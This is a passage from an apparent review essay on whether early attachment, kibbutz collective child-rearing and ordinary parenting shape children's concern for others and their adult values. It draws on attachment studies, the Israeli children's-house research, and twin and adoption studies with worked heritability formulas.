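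In the Minnesota sample, security correlated 0.20 with teachers' ratings of social competence, much as in the earlier meta-analyses. After adjustment for sex, ethnicity, the mother's education and the family's social position, no correlation with a social or emotional outcome was significant or larger than about 0.14. The Minnesota sample was too small to detect weak effects reliably. The larger study had enough participants to do so, but its correlations with social competence were only 0.06 to 0.09 even before adjustment. Combining three measures of attachment taken between 15 and 36 months raised the correlation with teachers' ratings to 0.23, so a single observation probably understates the relationship.

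In Minnesota, attachment security correlated more strongly with academic skills (0.34) than with any social outcome, although attachment theorists had generally expected it to matter more for relationships than for schoolwork. This suggests that secure babies often have other advantages, such as parents who talk and read to them more. The mother's sensitivity, meaning how well she noticed and responded to her child's signals, predicted later social behaviour better than attachment did. This may be partly because researchers observed sensitivity four times, up to age three and a half.

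Attachment also changes as people grow up. In 2000 Everett Waters and colleagues reported that 72% of 50 mostly middle-class Americans had the same classification, secure or insecure, at age one and at about twenty. In the same year, the Minnesota researchers found no significant continuity between infancy and age nineteen in 57 of their participants, whose lives had been much less stable. A 2013 meta-analysis by Martin Pinquart and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.39 between earlier and later attachment, but no significant stability over gaps longer than 15 years. Secure one-year-olds are therefore only modestly more likely than insecure ones to become secure adults. Groh and colleagues point out that even lasting effects of early attachment might reflect parents continuing to treat their children the same way.

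### Making adults feel secure

Experimenters cannot assign babies to insecure attachments, but they can briefly make adults feel more secure. *Enhancing the "Broaden and Build" Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* describes methods such as showing participants a Picasso drawing of a mother cradling her baby, having them read words like "hug" and "love", or asking them to picture the face of someone who comforts them. Experimenters sometimes flash the name of such a person too briefly for participants to notice it.

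In 2005 Mario Mikulincer, Phillip Shaver and colleagues used these methods in experiments on compassion. In some, participants watched a woman perform increasingly unpleasant tasks and could offer to take her place when she became too distressed to stroke a tarantula. *Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, reports that reminders of security increased both compassion and helping in all five of the team's experiments.

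The success of all five experiments is slightly suspicious, because if each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Other famous experiments in which brief, unnoticed cues seemed to change people's behaviour have failed when other laboratories repeated them. The review cites similar findings from another team, but a large repetition with a published plan would be much more convincing.

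Even if reminders of safety reliably made people more helpful, that would not show that childhood attachment creates compassion. People may help more when they feel safe because they have attention to spare for others. If so, the reminder lets them act on concern they already had, much as harmless companions seem to have allowed Harlow's isolated monkeys to play.

### Does security cause the difference?

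Genes shared by mother and child could also explain why secure children tend to be kinder. Twin studies suggest that a baby's own genes have little influence on whether the baby is securely attached, although one study of 15-year-old twins found that attachment security was about 40% heritable. The results for babies don't rule out a genetic explanation, because the same genes could influence how a mother treats her baby and, once inherited, how the child treats others.

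A baby's temperament is a less likely explanation. Groh and colleagues found that secure babies were only slightly less prone to distress and anger than insecure ones (0.13 of a standard deviation). But parental sensitivity doesn't explain most of the difference in attachment either. Madigan, Deneault and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.25 between sensitivity and secure attachment among 22,914 pairs of children and caregivers, so sensitivity accounts for about 6% of the variation in security.

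Randomised trials of parenting programmes avoid the genetic problem. In the 1990s Dymphna van den Boom worked with 100 irritable babies from poor Dutch families. Half of the mothers received three home visits that taught them to notice and respond to their babies' signals. Their babies were more often securely attached at age one and got on better with other children at three and a half. This is close to what attachment theory predicts, but one trial of this size could easily exaggerate the benefit.

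A larger body of evidence comes from trials of a programme in which parents watch videos of themselves with their child while a coach points out what the child seems to want. Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues, whose group developed the programme, combined 25 randomised trials with more than 2,000 parents and other caregivers. The programme made parents more sensitive and children more secure (a correlation of 0.23 between receiving the programme and security), but had no significant effect on children's aggression and defiance (0.07). The benefits might take years to appear, or might show up more in kindness than in good behaviour. Still, if security strongly affected how children treat others, we would expect a clearer improvement.

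### More than one caring mother

Bowlby's early writing and much of the later research concentrated on mothers, but in many societies grandmothers, aunts and older children do much of the childcare. *Comparing Attachment Networks During Middle Childhood in Two Contrasting Cultural Contexts* describes growing criticism that attachment researchers have treated Western ideals of childhood as universal. Among Nso farmers in Cameroon, for example, many people look after a baby, and mothers value a calm baby who will go to anyone. Such a baby might ignore his mother's return in the Strange Situation simply because he is used to other people's company.

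The procedure can give misleading results even in rich countries. In a study in northern Germany, where parents encouraged early independence, about half of the babies were classified as avoidant. In a Japanese study, none were, but about a third were classified as resistant. Those babies had rarely been away from their mothers, so three minutes alone may have been much more frightening for them.

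Mothers don't always become devoted to a baby straight away. *What we have changed our minds about* describes observations by the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes in a very poor community. Mothers there apparently felt little sorrow when their babies died, yet they became loving mothers to later children and to some babies who survived after their mothers had given up on them.

*Attachment histories and futures*, a reply by attachment researchers to the historian Marga Vicedo, accepts some of this criticism of Bowlby's popular writing from the 1950s. But it argues that later researchers recognise how much caregiving depends on culture and on help from other people. Their measures of sensitivity don't prescribe particular behaviour, so a mother who carries her baby all day and feeds him at the first whimper can count as very sensitive without ever playing peekaboo. Ainsworth had studied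 families in Uganda before she devised the Strange Situation. *Universality and Normativity of the Attachment Theory* cites a review in which van IJzendoorn and Abraham Sagi took studies from Africa, China, Israel, Japan and Indonesia as support for the theory's universality.

These replies make a good case that babies everywhere become attached to their caregivers. They are less convincing on whether a secure classification leads to a better conscience everywhere, since most of the long-term evidence comes from North America and Europe. Even there, fathers seem to matter as well as mothers. Deneault, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, in *Child-father attachment in early childhood and behavior problems*, found a correlation of 0.18 between insecure attachment to fathers and problems such as aggression, about the same as for mothers.

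People grow up to love their families and help their neighbours in societies that look after babies in very different ways. Ordinary concern for others therefore can't depend on having one devoted mother, although it may well depend on children having somebody to care for them. Israel's kibbutzim moved much further from the Western pattern, since many of their children slept away from both parents.

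## What happened to children raised collectively in kibbutzim?

The members of a traditional kibbutz, usually several hundred people, owned everything together and received equal incomes. For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutzim also raised their children together. The children had enough food, caring adults and constant company, but they lived in a children's house and slept apart from their parents. Kibbutzim are therefore much better evidence than the Romanian orphanages of what happens when a community takes over most of a family's work without neglecting the children.

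### Life in the children's house

*"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes how collective child-rearing changed over 70 years. In the early decades, two or three caregivers looked after 12 to 18 children, fed the babies on a strict schedule and limited parents' visits. After the 1940s, groups shrank to between four and seven children, and maternity leave grew from six weeks to three or four months. From the early 1960s, mothers also visited the infants' house every day, a visit people jokingly called the "love hour". By a child's second year, the caregiver, or *metapelet*, was in charge of most meals, toilet training and manners.

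Children spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents, who then took them back to the children's house and put them to bed. At night, two watchwomen, who changed weekly, were responsible for every child under twelve in the kibbutz. They made rounds and listened over intercoms. In a worldwide sample of 183 societies, none had infants sleep away from their parents.

Each child also belonged to a peer group that stayed together even when caregivers and teachers changed. Members of the same group hardly ever married each other.

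### Why it began and why it ended

The founders were mostly young Jews from Eastern Europe who wanted to escape the patriarchal families they had grown up in. They hoped that if the community fed, washed and taught the children, women could work as men's equals, fathers could be affectionate instead of authoritarian, and children would learn to share and to put the group before themselves. Their most ambitious hope was to produce a new type of human being.

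Children also slept apart from their parents for practical reasons. Early kibbutzim were poor and often in danger, so the children slept in the only brick building while the adults lived in tents. Educators later added the psychoanalytic argument that sleeping apart would spare children from seeing their parents have sex and from Oedipal conflicts with them.

Some members had doubts about children's houses by the 1950s, and a few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home. The movement for change grew in the 1960s and 1970s, as kibbutzim became rich enough to build larger family homes. Women led it, although the system was supposed to free them. *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence* (Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues, 2019) reports that nearly 80% of kibbutz children born in 1975 started life in a children's house, compared with about 25% of those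 born in 1985 and almost none by 1991. During the Gulf War that year, people feared that an Iraqi missile might hit a full children's house, and 14% of kibbutzim closed theirs.

Baram, on the Lebanese border, was the last kibbutz to agree to send its children home, by a vote of 134 to 27. The South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents* quotes a young mother there: "I want to be at his bedside when he cries at night."

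### What the nights did to attachment

In 1985 Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported that babies who slept in children's houses were less often securely attached to their mothers than babies in Israeli city day care. They could not tell whether the sleeping arrangement or something else about kibbutz life caused the difference. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 23 babies who slept communally with 25 from kibbutzim where babies slept at home. Both groups spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in an infants' house. The researchers tested the babies in the Strange Situation at 14 to 22 months, and the people who classified their attachment did not know where they slept.

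| Study | Babies | Attached to | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | City day care | Mother | 75% |
| 1985 | Kibbutz, sleeping communally | Mother | 59% |
| 1985 | Kibbutz, sleeping communally | Father | 67% |
| 1985 | Kibbutz, sleeping communally | Caregiver | 53% |
| 1994 | Kibbutz, sleeping communally | Mother | 48% |
| 1994 | Kibbutz, sleeping at home | Mother | 80% |

Babies who slept at home spent equally long days away from their mothers and did as well as city babies, so the long days evidently did not cause the insecurity. All the insecure babies in the 1994 study were resistant rather than avoidant, as we would expect of babies who find their mothers responsive by day and absent by night. The babies in children's houses cried at night about ten times a week, and the woman who came was often someone they barely knew. Ofrit Shapira Berman, a psychoanalyst who grew up on a kibbutz,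 recalls that "days were beautiful and rich in experiences while nights were almost pure terror".

The mothers who slept apart from their babies do not seem to have been less sensitive. Both groups of mothers behaved similarly when they played with their babies, and the babies had similar temperaments and daytime care. In a 1997 study, Sagi and colleagues used an interview to classify mothers by how they talked about their own childhood relationships. A mother's classification matched her baby's in 76% of pairs who slept at home but only 40% of pairs who slept apart. Whatever usually leads secure mothers to have secure babies apparently worked less well when they slept apart at night.

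Parents were not assigned to kibbutzim by lottery, so more family-minded parents could have ended up in those where babies slept at home.

Sagi and colleagues reply that the communal kibbutzim in their sample all voted to switch to home sleeping within about two years of the study, and that many had delayed only because they could not afford bigger homes. This is a good but incomplete answer, because Aviezer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, acknowledge that kibbutzim with home sleeping also tended to have more permissive parents and caregivers. The sample was also small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 58 percentage points.

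### How the children turned out

How securely a kibbutz baby was attached to the metapelet, the caregiver in the infants' house, predicted the child's behaviour at five better than attachment to either parent did. Children who had been securely attached to her were more empathic and independent in kindergarten. This may be partly because kindergarten resembled the infants' house, where they had formed that attachment. Still, the finding suggests that a paid caregiver can contribute to a child's concern for others.

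Some effects of communal sleeping lasted into adolescence. In *A "natural experiment" in childrearing ecologies and adolescents' attachment and separation representations* (2001), Miri Scharf compared 131 teenagers aged 16 to 18 from four backgrounds: the city, kibbutzim with home sleeping, kibbutzim with communal sleeping, and kibbutzim that had switched from communal to home sleeping before the teenager turned six. Those who kept sleeping communally were more often insecure in how they talked about their childhood relationships, and coped less well with imagined separations. Those who moved home before six resembled the city teenagers.

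Early nights without parents seem to have had little lasting effect on the teenagers who moved home. If those nights were harmful because they fell in a sensitive period during infancy, these teenagers should have had problems too. However, with only about 33 teenagers per group on average, Scharf could have missed a modest effect.

By adulthood, people raised collectively on kibbutzim differ very little from others in how they approach close relationships. *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood* (Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran, 2020) compared 735 adults who had slept in children's houses with 450 who had not grown up on a kibbutz. The kibbutz group was slightly less comfortable with closeness (3.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.53), but the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety about relationships or avoidance of them. The gap in closeness was larger among people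 who were very anxious or had very low self-esteem, so collective upbringing may have suited a minority badly. Many participants came from Facebook groups for people who grew up on kibbutzim, whose members may have unusually fond or bitter memories.

### From Spiro and Bettelheim to later evidence

The best-known early accounts were gloomier. The anthropologist Melford Spiro wrote in 1958 that kibbutz children often felt rejected by their caregivers, suffered from other children's aggression and became withdrawn. In *The Children of the Dream* (1969), the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim described them as emotionally flat, which he attributed to a childhood without extremes of love or hate. Both still thought the children became capable adults.

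Critics pointed out that many of these early observations were unsystematic, sometimes second-hand, and lacked a comparison group. The psychologist Albert Rabin did compare kibbutz children with children from a *moshav*, a village that shares some work but leaves childcare to families, and he studied both groups again 20 years later. By then they had become very similar in education, in how they behaved as husbands and wives, and in how much they identified with their parents. The kibbutz group showed some sign of finding intimate friendship harder, so Bettelheim may have noticed something real and exaggerated it. Other researchers noted low rates of crime and drug abuse among young people from kibbutzim.

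### Did they become more cooperative?

In 1969 Ariella Shapira and Millard Madsen reported an experiment in which four children sat around a board, each holding a string attached to the same pen. No child could steer the pen alone. When the whole group earned a prize for drawing a line through all four targets, both city and kibbutz groups cooperated. When each child won a prize for reaching their own target, the city children tended to pull against one another, while the kibbutz children mostly kept taking turns.

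The kibbutz children may have valued cooperation more. But they were also used to solving problems with the same few companions, and anyone who grabbed a prize would have to live with the others that night. In observations of younger children, those in kibbutz nurseries fought less over toys than city children did, but they were more verbally aggressive and less emotionally involved with their peers.

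In *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias* (2006), Ruffle and Sosis had adult kibbutz members and city residents play a game for money with anonymous partners. Kibbutz members cooperated more with other kibbutz members than with city residents, and with city residents they cooperated just as much as city residents did. They may have cared more about fellow members, or only expected them to cooperate in return.

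Ruffle and Sosis attribute most of the members' cooperativeness to self-selection rather than upbringing. People who dislike sharing can leave a kibbutz and people who like it can join, so members would be unusually cooperative even if the children's houses had no effect. An earlier draft of their paper reported that growing up on a kibbutz made members less willing to cooperate with each other. The published summary omits this claim, which suggests that the evidence for it was weak.

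Kibbutz children seem to have picked up the local ideology. *Economic socialization in the kibbutz and the town in Israel* (1990) found that they gave more socialist answers to questions about the economy than city children, who gave more capitalist ones, though the differences were not very large. Self-selection is a less likely explanation here, since children do not choose where to live. But their parents did, and parents pass on opinions in any kind of home. A child who says that everyone should earn the same may also just be repeating what adults say.

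### Parents, peers and exam results

Studies of kibbutz values mostly compare kibbutz children with outsiders, which mixes the effect of the children's houses with the effects of everything else about kibbutz life. Ebenstein and colleagues avoided this by using records of 36,369 people born between 1974 and 1993 to compare children born on the same kibbutz before and after its children's house closed. Because members shared their income, wealthier parents could not simply buy their children a better education.

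Each extra year of parents' schooling raised a child's chance of qualifying for higher education by about 1.5 percentage points among children who grew up at home, but by only about one point among those who spent their whole childhood in a children's house. Average results hardly changed, but the houses helped children whose parents had little education and held back those whose parents had a lot.

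Children in the houses also seemed to resemble their peers more. The link between a child's exam success and that of others about the same age on the same kibbutz rose from 0.31 to 0.43 for boys and from 0.26 to 0.36 for girls. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, and a good or bad caregiver could have affected a whole group at once. The weaker influence of parents is better established, and genes can't explain it, because children inherited their parents' genes in either arrangement. Values might follow the same pattern, but we can't tell that from exam results.

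### Why the family and the market came back

Most kibbutz children probably developed normally because they had what children in Romanian orphanages lacked. Each caregiver looked after three or four toddlers rather than a whole ward, and the children saw their parents every day. Kibbutzim are therefore good evidence that children can develop normally when their parents don't do most of the childcare. They can't show that children would develop normally without parents, because no kibbutz raised children that way.

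The arrangement may even have protected children's attachment to their parents. Caregivers taught manners and enforced rules, while parents had a few free hours each day for affection. In one survey, between a quarter and a third of caregivers left their jobs each year, so a child's parents were usually the adults who stayed longest.

Parents also remained attached to their children. Some of the mothers who campaigned for children to sleep at home had grown up in children's houses, which is hard to explain if people simply absorb the family life they grew up with. An innate drive to care for one's own baby could explain their campaign, but so could disappointment with work. Men never took over the caregiving jobs, and many women who disliked the jobs open to them put their energy into motherhood instead.

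Economic equality did not last either. A severe financial crisis hit the kibbutzim in the mid-1980s, and from the late 1990s many began to pay members according to what their work could earn on the market. *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) studied how members' opinions changed after these reforms. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022), the more members were exposed to markets, the more they came to favour them, but their support for redistribution to the poor did not fall.

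Decades of living in an egalitarian community therefore did not fix people's economic views for life. Members may still have cared about equality when they gave up equal pay. Many kibbutzim were short of money and afraid that their most skilled members would leave, and the reformed ones generally kept some common property and a safety net for low earners.

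## Does ordinary parenting shape adult values?

Most children grow up with one or two parents, not in a children's house. Nearly all of their homes provide food, conversation and affection, but they differ in many other ways, such as how often the family prays or argues about politics. Twin and adoption studies, which Steven Byrnes also draws on, are the best way to find out whether such differences still affect the children's values decades later.

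### How twin studies work

Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home. In the classical twin design, which Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues (2023) review in *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour*, researchers compare how similar identical twins are to each other in some trait with how similar fraternal twins are.

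They then divide the differences between people into three shares. Heritability, written A, is the share associated with genetic differences. Shared environment, written C, is the share associated with growing up in the same home. Non-shared environment, written E, is the rest, including chance and measurement error.

Identical twins share both their genes and their home, so their correlation should be rMZ = A + C. Fraternal twins share the home but only half of the genetic effects, so theirs should be rDZ = ½A + C. (MZ and DZ stand for monozygotic and dizygotic, meaning from one egg and from two.) Solving these equations gives:

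- A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- C = 2rDZ − rMZ
- E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that twins rate how much they value tradition, and that the ratings correlate 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. Then the share of variance due to genes (A) is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, the share due to the shared environment (C) is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, and the remainder (E) is 0.55. The home seems to account for only 5% of the differences, but its effect need not be negligible, because a child whose home is one standard deviation above average in whatever encourages respect for tradition would score about 0.22 standard deviations higher.

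These shares describe differences between people, not how any one person developed, so a lesson that every family taught equally well would add nothing to C. A highly heritable trait can also still change. Collins, Maccoby and colleagues (2000), in *Contemporary Research on Parenting*, give the example of height. Its heritability is above 0.90, but grandparents born in Japan are considerably shorter, on average, than their grandchildren who grew up in the United States.

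### When the home's share comes out negative

The formulas sometimes give impossible answers. For *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 how much they resembled people with various aims. Scores for benevolence, which means caring about the people around you, correlated 0.50 in identical twins and 0.17 in same-sex fraternal twins. A is therefore 0.66, E is 0.50 and C is −0.16, which is impossible because the home cannot account for a negative share of the differences.

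The usual explanation is that some genes have an effect only in combination, which geneticists call a non-additive effect. Identical twins share every combination, but fraternal twins rarely inherit the same whole set. This makes fraternal twins less than half as similar as identical twins, so C is negative.

Chance could also explain the German result. This comparison included fewer than 140 pairs of each kind of twin, so the estimate of C could easily be off by 0.2. Chance is a less likely explanation for a result in *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, which covers more than 400 pairs of each kind. Persistence scores correlated 0.56 in identical twins and 0.11 in fraternal twins, so the formula gives a C of −0.34. The published estimate is zero because the standard statistical model does not allow a negative share.

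Non-additive effects can also hide the home's influence. Suppose ordinary genetic effects account for 30% of the differences in some value, combinations of genes for 20%, and the home for 10%. Identical twins would correlate 0.60. Fraternal twins would correlate about 0.25, since they would share half of the ordinary genetic effects, hardly any of the combinations, and the home. The formula would then give a C of −0.10, and researchers might conclude the home made no difference.

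### Are identical twins a fair comparison?

The twin method relies on the equal-environments assumption, which holds that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. Collins and colleagues point out that parents do treat identical twins more alike. If this makes the twins' values more alike, the formulas overestimate A and underestimate C.

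Some similar treatment doesn't bias twin studies, because dressing twins alike is unlikely to make them equally honest. Parents may also treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, in which case the similarity began with their genes. But the assumptions behind twin studies can greatly affect the results. When Bingley, Cappellari and Tatsiramos (2023) relaxed them in *On the Origins of Socio-Economic Inequalities*, using data on Danish twins, their spouses and their children, shared environments accounted for about half of the differences in schooling and genes for only 9%. Values may not follow the same pattern, because schooling depends more directly on what a family can offer.

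Couples who resemble each other cause the opposite error. If conservatives marry conservatives, fraternal twins will share more than half of the genes that influence conservatism, and the extra similarity will inflate the formulas' estimate of the home's influence.

Adoption studies don't rely on comparing twins. Adoptive parents and their children are no more genetically alike than strangers, so if they have similar values, the environment must be responsible, unless agencies matched children to similar families. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that these families are useful because, when parents pass on their culture, the resulting family resemblance can look just like genetic inheritance.

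Adoption studies are limited because agencies choose adoptive parents carefully, so the homes are more alike than homes in general and hardly ever include severe neglect. Collins and colleagues cite the psychologist Mike Stoolmiller, who argued that correcting for this would raise estimates of C by up to 50%.

### Personal values and concern for others

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of personal values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally mattered less than genes. The non-shared environment contributed to every value.

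The home seems to explain little of the difference in children's values even at age seven, when we might expect it to matter most. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) asked 174 pairs of Israeli twins to sort 20 cartoon stickers by how important the pictured aims were to them. Genes accounted for 29% of the differences in how much the children valued other people's welfare, and the non-shared environment accounted for the rest. The shared environment contributed only to differences in openness to change (a liking for novelty and independence), accounting for 19% of them. All these estimates are imprecise because only 62 of the pairs were identical twins.

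Kandler and colleagues also questioned the twins' parents, so they could separate the parents' influence from other things that twins share. If genes alone make parents and children similar, their correlation should be about half of A, and any further similarity suggests that parents pass on their values in other ways. On average across eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, parental influence for 1%, and other surroundings that twins share, perhaps including friends, for 7%. The correlations between parents and children ranged from −0.02 to 0.23, so there was little similarity to explain.

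This is good evidence that children of primary school age don't simply copy their parents' priorities. But it doesn't show that parents have no effect on their children's values. A mother may make her son kinder by being patient with him, even if she cares more about achievement than kindness herself. Kandler and colleagues would not have counted this as parental influence, because they looked for parents and children who gave the same value the same importance. Parents and children also rated benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. Most parents may be teaching the same ranking, which would not create differences between families.

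Studies of character find somewhat larger effects of the home. Among the Swedish twins, scores for cooperativeness correlated 0.59 in identical twins and 0.40 in fraternal twins, so C is 0.21. *The genetic and environmental structure of the character sub-scales* reports a C of 0.10 for empathy, 0.07 for helpfulness and 0.17 for compassion in adolescents. One reason for the difference may be that the Israeli and German researchers measured how important each value was compared with the others. If a good home made a child care more about kindness, achievement and safety together, these relative scores would not show it.

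For most traits, C is larger in young children than in adults. The table's figures for kind behaviour come from Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin's 2006 study of British twins, and those for antisocial behaviour come from Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman's 2002 meta-analysis of twin and adoption studies. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked American men how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite the figures for religious values.

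| Trait | C when younger | C when older |
|---|---|---|
| Kind behaviour | 47% at age 2 | 3% at age 7 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 20% in childhood | 9% in adulthood |
| Being religious | 56% in childhood | 18% in the early thirties |
| Religious values | 44% in adolescence | 37% in young adulthood |

Part of the decline may be due to who does the rating. A mother who rates both of her twins generously makes them look more alike, which inflates C, whereas adults usually rate themselves. But parents rated the British twins at both ages, so a change of rater can't explain the sharp fall in C for kind behaviour. A more likely explanation is that older children spend more time away from home and increasingly choose their own friends and activities. A naturally gentle girl can then seek out gentle friends, even if her family is rough.

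### Politics and religion

The home has more influence on which group a person joins than on the opinions they hold. In a 2005 study of American adult twins, the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found that genes accounted for 43% of the differences in general political ideology, measured by opinions on 28 topics, and the shared environment for 22%. For identification with the Republican or Democratic party, genes accounted for 14% and the shared environment for 41%.

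Religion follows a similar pattern. Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues concluded in 1999 that people acquire their religious affiliation mainly through culture, while genes have a moderate influence on religious attitudes and practices. This makes sense, because genes might make someone devout but could hardly determine their denomination, just as they could hardly determine which language they speak.

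Twin studies may exaggerate the home's influence on political opinions, because couples often share their politics. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues allowed for this in *Not by Twins Alone* (2010) by adding data from the twins' parents and other siblings. They concluded that genes accounted for even more of the differences in most political attitudes than earlier studies had suggested. In 2009 Hatemi and other colleagues had reported that the home strongly influenced political attitudes in adolescence, and that genetic influence appeared only in early adulthood, among people who had left their parents' home.

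An adoption study found that parents had a more lasting influence. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, examined seven attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. For most of these attitudes, both parents influenced their children through genes and through the environment they provided. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while environmental effects were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

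These adoptees had been adults for more than a decade, so they were not just repeating what they heard at home. "Parental environment" may include more than parenting, though. Parents also choose a town, a school and perhaps a church, and an adoptee who settles nearby may keep hearing the same opinions from neighbours. Still, egalitarianism is a view about how to treat other people, not just a group label, so the home's influence on adult values seems to extend beyond affiliation.

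### Harris's case against parents

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of psychology textbooks, was the best-known critic of the belief that parents shape personality, which she called the nurture assumption. In a 1995 article and a 1998 book, she argued that parents have hardly any lasting effect on their children's personalities apart from the genes they pass on, and that peer groups matter much more.

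Harris pointed out that good parenting and well-behaved children may go together because parents and children share genes, or because parents treat easy children better. Collins and colleagues accept that earlier researchers often ignored these possibilities, but argue that newer research deals with them better. They describe a study in which children who had been difficult infants received harsher parenting at age four. The harsher parenting predicted aggression and defiance in early adolescence, even after the researchers took the children's infant temperament into account. This is evidence that the children's temperament doesn't fully explain the link, although hot-tempered parents might still pass on genes for aggression.

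Harris used twin and adoption studies to argue that growing up in the same home hardly makes siblings more alike as adults. Collins and colleagues reply that the results depend heavily on how researchers measure behaviour. Estimates of environmental influence tend to be largest when researchers observe children directly and smallest when they rely on parents' reports, the most common method. Maccoby (2000) likewise warns, in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children*, that heritability estimates for the same trait vary widely between samples. She thinks there is clear evidence that parents influence their children.

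A small C also doesn't show that parents have little effect, because the same parenting can affect two children differently, as it seemed to with Kochanska's fearful and fearless toddlers. If a father's lectures on charity make one daughter generous and the other resentful, they don't make the sisters more alike and so don't add to C.

Harris also argued that children learn how to behave separately in each setting, and that they take what they learned outside the home into adulthood. Her favourite example was the children of immigrants, who may speak their parents' language at home but soon speak like their friends everywhere else. Her argument is convincing for accents, but many values are less visible to other children. A girl's classmates quickly notice a foreign accent, but they may never learn how guilty she feels about lying to her grandmother. According to a review of *The Nurture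 Assumption*, Harris conceded that families may pass on religion and ways of preparing food, because these are private matters.

Vandell (2000), in *Parents, Peer Groups, and Other Socializing Influences*, disputed three of Harris's claims: that parents' behaviour has no long-term effect, that peer groups are the main environmental influence, and that what children learn in one relationship does not carry over to others. The kibbutz studies weakly support Vandell on the last point, since babies' attachment to their caregiver predicted their later empathy.

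Harris (2000) replied that Vandell had attributed to her some views she did not hold. She also acknowledged that one proposition of her theory was still largely untested. Years later, she told Scientific American that most developmental psychologists still disagreed with her.

### Why the leftover share is not evidence for peers

Harris's positive claim about peers needs evidence of its own. For many traits, genes account for about half of the differences between adults and the shared home for very little, so the non-shared environment must account for the rest. Researchers calculate this remaining share by subtraction and usually don't know what is in it, so its large size doesn't show that it consists mainly of the influence of friends and classmates.

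Part of E is measurement error. When Kandler and colleagues corrected for unreliable answers, the average E for children's values fell from 65% to 50%. The rest could include the effects of an illness, a car accident, an inspiring teacher or a first girlfriend, or random differences in how two genetically identical brains develop. It also includes the effects of parents treating their children differently.

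Some peer influence counts towards C rather than E. Identical twins often have the same friends and sit in the same classroom. If those friends make both twins more rebellious, the effect is part of C, just as a parent's would be. A large E is therefore no better evidence for Harris's view than for the view that chance matters most.

In 2000 Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed studies that measured siblings' different experiences directly. Differences in how parents treated siblings typically accounted for about 2% of the variation in outcomes, and differences in peers and teachers for about 5%. These differences leave nearly all of E unexplained.

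### Twins whose mother prefers one of them

Identical twins can also help show whether parenting matters, because a mother may feel warmer towards one of them. If the favoured twin then turns out differently, genes and anything else the twins share can't explain the difference.

Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Parenting in childhood predicts personality in early adulthood*, a study of 2,232 British twins. When the twins were 5 and again when they were 10, their mothers spoke about each child for five minutes. One mother called her daughter "my ray of sunshine", while another said she wished she had never had her child. Raters scored the recordings for warmth and dissatisfaction. At 18, each twin met a different interviewer, who knew nothing about the earlier results and rated the twin's personality.

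The table shows how much higher a young person scored, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of extra affection.

| Trait at 18 | All participants | Compared with an identical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | −0.03 (not significant) |

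Agreeableness is the closest of these traits to concern for others, since the interviewers judged whether the twins were considerate, rude or spiteful. An effect of 0.13 would move a young person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because measurement error lowers the estimate more when researchers compare twins with each other. Relatives' ratings of the twins gave a similar overall pattern.

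The mothers might have been responding to existing differences between the twins. A twin who is easier to like at five will probably get more affection and may still be more likeable at 18. Adjusting for behavioural and emotional problems at five made little difference to the results, which makes this explanation less likely, but twins without such problems can still differ in how likeable they are.

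It is less clear that ordinary differences in affection influence agreeableness. When Wertz and colleagues excluded the 147 families with evidence of maltreatment, the effect on agreeableness fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. The effects on openness and conscientiousness stayed about the same size. Maltreatment may therefore account for much of the apparent effect on agreeableness, the trait that matters most here, although the smaller sample also made any effect harder to detect.

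In an earlier study, published in 2018, Rebecca Waller and colleagues used the same method to examine callousness in 227 pairs of identical twins aged 6 to 11. The twin who received less warmth and harsher treatment tended to be more callous. However, the children were still living at home, and parents reported on both their own behaviour and the children's, so a parent who was annoyed with one twin may have described that twin as cold.

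Both studies measure only what differs between twins. If a mother is equally loving to both, whatever good this does them will not appear in the results. The findings do show that E may include some of parents' influence, although twin researchers often assume it includes none.

### Parents' genes at work in the home

Some of parents' influence may also be included in A. Parents who pass on genes for a trait often provide surroundings that encourage it. A naturally cautious mother may choose a quiet village and traditional friends, and her son both inherits some of her caution and grows up in that village. Geneticists call this a passive gene–environment correlation. Kandler and colleagues estimated that it accounted for about 5% of the differences in how much children valued power, 4% for self-direction and 2% for benevolence.

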